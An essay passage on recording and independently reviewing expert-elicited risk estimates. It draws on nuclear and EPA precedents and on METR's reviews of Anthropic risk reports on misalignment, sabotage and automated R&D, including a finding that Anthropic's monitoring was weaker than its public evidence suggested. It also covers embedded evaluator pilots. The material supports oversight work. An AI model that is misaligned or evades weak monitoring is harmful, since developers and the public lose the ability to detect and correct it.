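In their summary of the biorisk study, Williams and colleagues define the event and describe the experts in some detail. For example, 78% had a doctorate, and the most common field was a branch of biology (46%), followed by medicine (26%). The summary charts the median estimates for six of the thirteen AI scenarios, but it does not include the full wording of the questions, the number of people who declined, the experts' interests, their individual answers or an expiry date.

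The chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, but this is a poor measure of how much the experts disagreed. With 46 experts, such an interval typically runs from about the 17th-lowest to the 30th-lowest answer, so the most worried third of the panel could have said 2% or 20% without changing it. A regulator also can't calculate the mean from the summary.

These gaps are in a short summary, and the full study, which Williams and colleagues link to, may fill them. But officials may read only the summary, so it should at least list what the full record contains, as Budnitz and colleagues ask of Tier 1. A sentence such as "individual answers are in Appendix C" would be enough.

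The malware workshop has the fullest account of its panel. The main omission is the answers of the two excluded experts, which the researchers could add to their table as two rows marked "excluded".

The ransomware study left only a partial record. From its published ranking of tasks, a reader can find the discrepancy over which task represents the AI of 2025, but can't work out whether the discrepancy changes the estimated loss by 1% or by half.

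The Delphi study made its data public. It also gives a good example of recording a change, because the researchers disclosed that they had raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe during pilot testing and explained why. If an expert gave catastrophe a 20% probability, readers would need her reasons as well as the number to know how she had interpreted that threshold.

Together, the four studies show that researchers can report refusals, individual answers, changes and a detailed aggregation method without much difficulty. A developer that calls such a record impractical would have to explain how small research teams produced most of its parts.

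### Can good paperwork hide a bad estimate?

A critic could object that a long checklist rewards complete paperwork over good estimates. A developer with a large compliance department could fill in all twelve rows for a panel of friendly experts who spent ten minutes on each question, while a better panel with no administrative staff might leave half the rows empty. Busy regulators will be tempted to check only that each document exists.

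A complete record doesn't make an estimate accurate. Written reasons are particularly weak evidence of careful thought, as the language-model panels showed. Documentation can also distort estimates. An expert who suspects that the risk is 3% but can defend only 0.5% in writing may enter 0.5%. The worksheet should therefore let experts label part of their answer as intuition.

A regulator that asks for raw materials, such as the original worksheets, the dated emails to people who declined and the file of simulated runs, gets evidence that is harder to invent than a page describing how "leading experts followed a rigorous process", which is easy to write and proves nothing. Raw materials are also easier for a small team to provide, because the study produces them anyway. The friendly panel would be easier to spot in such a record, which would show where its members worked, that nobody had declined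 to join, and that members gave only one-line reasons.

Regulators can also test the audit trail by having a reviewer pick answers at random, try to trace each one to a reason and a piece of evidence, and then recompute the published result. Suppose 25 experts gave eight answers each, and 20 of the 200 answers have no traceable reason. A random sample of 20 answers has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If the sample includes several, the reviewer should send the report back, even if the checklist looks complete.

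## Independent review and confidential evidence

A complete record is of little use until someone outside the team reads it. A reviewer who gets the whole file behind a panel's 1.5% estimate from the developer can judge whether the organisers followed their protocol, whether the experts considered the relevant evidence, and whether the published figure represents their views. She might discover that the organisers reworded a question after seeing the first answers, or that nobody showed the panel a trial that came out a month earlier. She might also find that an expert wrote "0.1%, or 5% if someone steals the model" but the spreadsheet lists only 0.1%.

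The reviewer can't certify that the risk is 1.5%, because she has no more frequency data than the panel had. If she privately thinks the risk is 5%, she should look for evidence or an argument that the panel missed and would have to answer. Without either, her 5% is just another opinion, from someone who has probably spent less time on the question.

### Reviewing while the panel works

Most peer reviewers see a study when it is finished. If they find a serious flaw in an elicitation then, the organisers can only add a caveat or start again. Someone reviewing the ransomware study's questions beforehand, for example, could have removed the ambiguity about average ransoms with one extra sentence.

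*Participatory peer review* gives reviewers that chance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidelines for earthquake studies build it into the process from the start:

1. The reviewers comment on the project plan, including the choice of participants.
2. They observe the workshops and send written comments after each one, and the study team replies in writing.
3. The team briefs them on preliminary results and sensitivity tests before running the final calculations.
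4. They read the draft report and write a closing letter, which the team publishes with the report, on whether it has dealt with their comments.

The reviewers look at the procedure and the technical reasoning. They do not make estimates, and the study team remains responsible for the result. The NRC's 2024 guidance adapts this approach to subjects other than earthquakes.

Reviewers who take part for months may become less independent. They may be reluctant to call a question ambiguous after approving it, and may come to like the people they are reviewing. Organisers can reduce this risk by adding one reviewer who sees only the final report. They should also publish the comments and replies so that readers can judge how thorough the review was. If reviewers only corrected spelling over six months, they probably did not review the work carefully.

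The AI evaluator Apollo Research makes a similar case for starting early in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. A review of a risk estimate can also come too late if the company has already acted on the estimate.

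### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators learned the drawbacks of late review from their own 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study, directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Some of the failure rates behind that figure came from expert judgement. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites.

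After criticism from Congress, the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In its 1978 report, the committee supported the method of breaking accidents down into smaller events, but it could not tell whether the resulting probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end, which had made peer review very difficult.

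The committee criticised one of the study's shortcuts, which shows how a precise figure can hide how little is known. Suppose two valves each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both valves fail together once in a million uses. If the valves always fail together, perhaps because the same technician maintains both, they do so once in 1,000 uses. For cases in between, the study took the geometric mean of these two rates, which here is about once in 32,000 uses. Nothing known about the valves supports that figure, and the true rate could be up to 32 times higher or lower.

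In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve leaked coolant and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Its ranking of dangers had held up better than its overall risk estimate, and interest in its methods revived.

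The NRC's next major risk study, NUREG-1150, covered five nuclear plants. It addressed the criticism about uncertainty by publishing ranges for its results, and the criticism about scrutability by setting out the experts' reasoning in supporting volumes. Outside reviewers of the first draft, released in 1987, objected to the way it used experts. The team then repeated the elicitation with a broader group of experts, trained them in estimating probabilities, and documented their reasons. A second draft followed in 1989 and, after another outside review, the final version came out in December 1990. Participatory reviewers could have raised the objections to the first elicitation before it took place.

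### Twelve experts on air pollution

The EPA used expert judgements alongside published data in 2006, when it tightened the daily limit on fine particles in the air. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing early deaths, so the result depended heavily on how many deaths a given reduction in pollution would avoid. Long-term studies of American adults had measured this, but their statistical margins of error did not account for other doubts, such as whether the researchers had measured people's exposure correctly. The agency therefore commissioned interviews with 12 leading experts, who gave probability ranges for the effect of pollution on deaths.

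| Basis for the estimate | Early deaths avoided in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Data from an American Cancer Society study | 2,500 |
| The 12 experts, lowest to highest | 1,200 to 13,000 |

The EPA kept the experts' answers separate instead of averaging them, so readers could see how much the results depended on which expert they believed. Its estimates of the total benefit ranged from $9 billion to $76 billion a year, against costs of about $5.4 billion, so the benefits exceeded the costs even on the most sceptical expert's answer. The EPA could use this comparison to inform the public but not to set the limit, because American law forbids it to consider costs when setting these standards.

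In 2002 a National Research Council committee advised the EPA to include uncertainty in its main analysis and to use formal expert judgement where data were lacking. It also wanted the EPA to show which results came from data and which from opinion. The 12 experts included leading authors of the published studies, which makes that distinction less clear. Agreement between the panel and the data was therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would have been.

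The agency later consulted its scientific advisers and chose an estimate closer to the data for a 2011 study of the Clean Air Act. It assumed that each microgram of fine particles removed from a cubic metre of air would cut adult deaths by about 1.06%, roughly midway between the results of the two main published studies.

An AI developer could present a panel's estimate of uplift next to the estimate implied by the best laboratory trial, and explain why the panel departed from it.

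### What METR could see

In AI, the most detailed outside reviews of risk assessments come from METR, which has examined several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made small wording changes and clarified some points but kept its conclusions.

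METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

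A regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know whether METR also accepted Anthropic's reasoning. The reasoning matters because a conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, while one based on good safeguards might hold for longer. Reviewers should therefore say whether they accept the developer's argument as well as its conclusion.

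METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November and drew on much more non-public data. METR also found the catastrophic risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show whether better access makes reviewers more critical.

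METR has also reviewed work in progress. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, and both the report and the review changed during the process. METR became involved earlier than reviewers do in ordinary peer review, but later than in the nuclear model, where reviewers start before anyone has made an estimate.

### Has anyone reviewed an elicited probability?

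No published review of an AI developer's risk report appears to have examined a panel's probability estimate itself, partly because the reports contain few of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims about different kinds of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

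To recompute "very unlikely", a reader would need numbers for the verbal estimates in the four claims and a rule for combining them. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the claims rest on independent evidence, and the reader would otherwise put the probability of the misalignment at 50%, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If the claims all reflect the same evidence, it could be as high as 15%. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this cannot replace an independent review.

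The nearest thing to a reviewed elicitation is a survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cited it in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

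In the following invented example, the small sample matters more than a miscounted answer. Suppose 15 employees answer "no" and a sixteenth leaves the question blank. If the 15 are a random sample of the staff, up to 18% of all staff could think "yes" (the upper 95% confidence limit). Counting the blank as a "no" lowers that limit only to 17%, whereas asking 100 people and getting no "yes" would lower it to 3%.

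METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. Reviewers of draft elicitations should do the same, because a reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell how many errors the team made on its own.

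### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In October 2026, reviewers began to get access to more than documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

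OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) covers the veto that Anthropic gave up.

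| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, including on the limits of the access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

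The Transluce agreement addresses several ways a company could quietly weaken a review. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access, and will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can also say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. However, OpenAI must approve the individual staff, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

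The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would seriously hinder review of a risk estimate. A model is still internal before its release, so the public could not read the findings until after the release decision they were meant to inform. The board committee could read them, but it belongs to the same organisation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed it as a voluntary step. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo Research said on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much to allow a definite finding. The public knows about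 this limit because the agreement lets Apollo discuss it.

These programmes focus on models, tests and safeguards. To review an elicitation, the same people would also need to see the invitations to experts, sit in on the discussions and read the individual answers.

### What to keep secret, and how

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence on hard scientific questions and form their own view, rather than having to trust an evaluator's judgement. Reading the evidence would also show them which evaluators are good. Cotra, who works at METR, concedes that perfect openness is impossible. In a report on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

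Publishing the full record of an elicitation is harder when it concerns biological weapons. An expert's reasons may explain how to get past a difficult laboratory step, and the evidence pack may describe an unreleased model. Some experts will give an honest estimate only if their employer can't connect it to them. If organisers publish everything, experts will write less, so even a complete record will be uninformative.

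Each of the main remedies leaves outsiders with something to take on trust.

| Remedy | What it protects | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with security clearance | Hazardous details and trade secrets | The reviewers' competence and independence |
| Coded identities | Experts' willingness to speak freely | Whoever holds the key to the codes |
| Redaction log | Particular passages | The descriptions of what is missing |
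| Sealed deposit | The whole record, for a time | That the record was complete when sealed |

Cleared reviewers can see everything, so they are the best choice for dangerous technical material. But few virologists have clearance and no stake in the outcome, and whoever grants clearance can exclude critics. At a minimum, a developer that rejects a reviewer should have to state a reason that an outside body can check.

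Coded identities worked for the EPA, which published the names of its 12 experts on particles but labelled their answers A to L. If a written reason would identify its author, the organisers can publish a paraphrase and let the reviewer compare it with the original.

A redaction log lists every removed passage, with its length, the ground for removing it, and who decided. The most useful entry would be whether the passage would raise or lower a reader's estimate. In METR's October review, the examples missing from the public report made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, so someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. If nine out of ten redactions would move the estimate in the same direction, readers should adjust for that even though they can't see the details. The reviewer should record the direction, since the developer has an interest in the answer.

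In a *sealed deposit*, an independent archive holds the full record until a court, a regulator or a later reviewer opens it. The developer can also publish a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from its contents. Anyone who later opens the file can compute the hash again, and if even one answer has changed from 5% to 0.5%, the strings won't match. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short record by computing hashes for every plausible set of answers. A matching hash proves only that nobody altered the file after the hash was published, so it wouldn't reveal whether the organisers had already left out an expert's answers.

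The remedies work best together because different parts of one record need different protection. For a panel on biological risk, the developer could publish the questions, the coded answers and the calculation, give cleared reviewers the technical reasons, and deposit everything else. The probabilities can usually be public, unless an attacker could learn from a table of them which step AI makes much easier. In that case, the developer could publish the combined result and let cleared reviewers confirm the steps behind it.

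### Volunteers and regulators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and METR can't stop a company from releasing a model. The NRC, by contrast, can refuse a licence if an applicant withholds the record of an elicitation.

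This is a strong objection to treating voluntary review as a form of regulation, but a weaker one to voluntary review itself. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey without any legal powers. A regulator also doesn't guarantee good review. The Reactor Safety Study was the regulator's own, and three years passed before the Lewis committee reported on its faults. An agency that has never reviewed an AI elicitation would also have to learn what to ask for, and it could learn this from voluntary reviews.

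Volunteer reviewers can't force a company to undergo a full review. A company that expects an embarrassing result can narrow the scope, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did, or commission no panel. Developers can make this harder now by agreeing to publish the terms of every review, the reasons for any refusal of access, and a notice if they end a review early, which would at least make a withdrawal visible. Only a legal duty can make a developer produce a record it wants to withhold.
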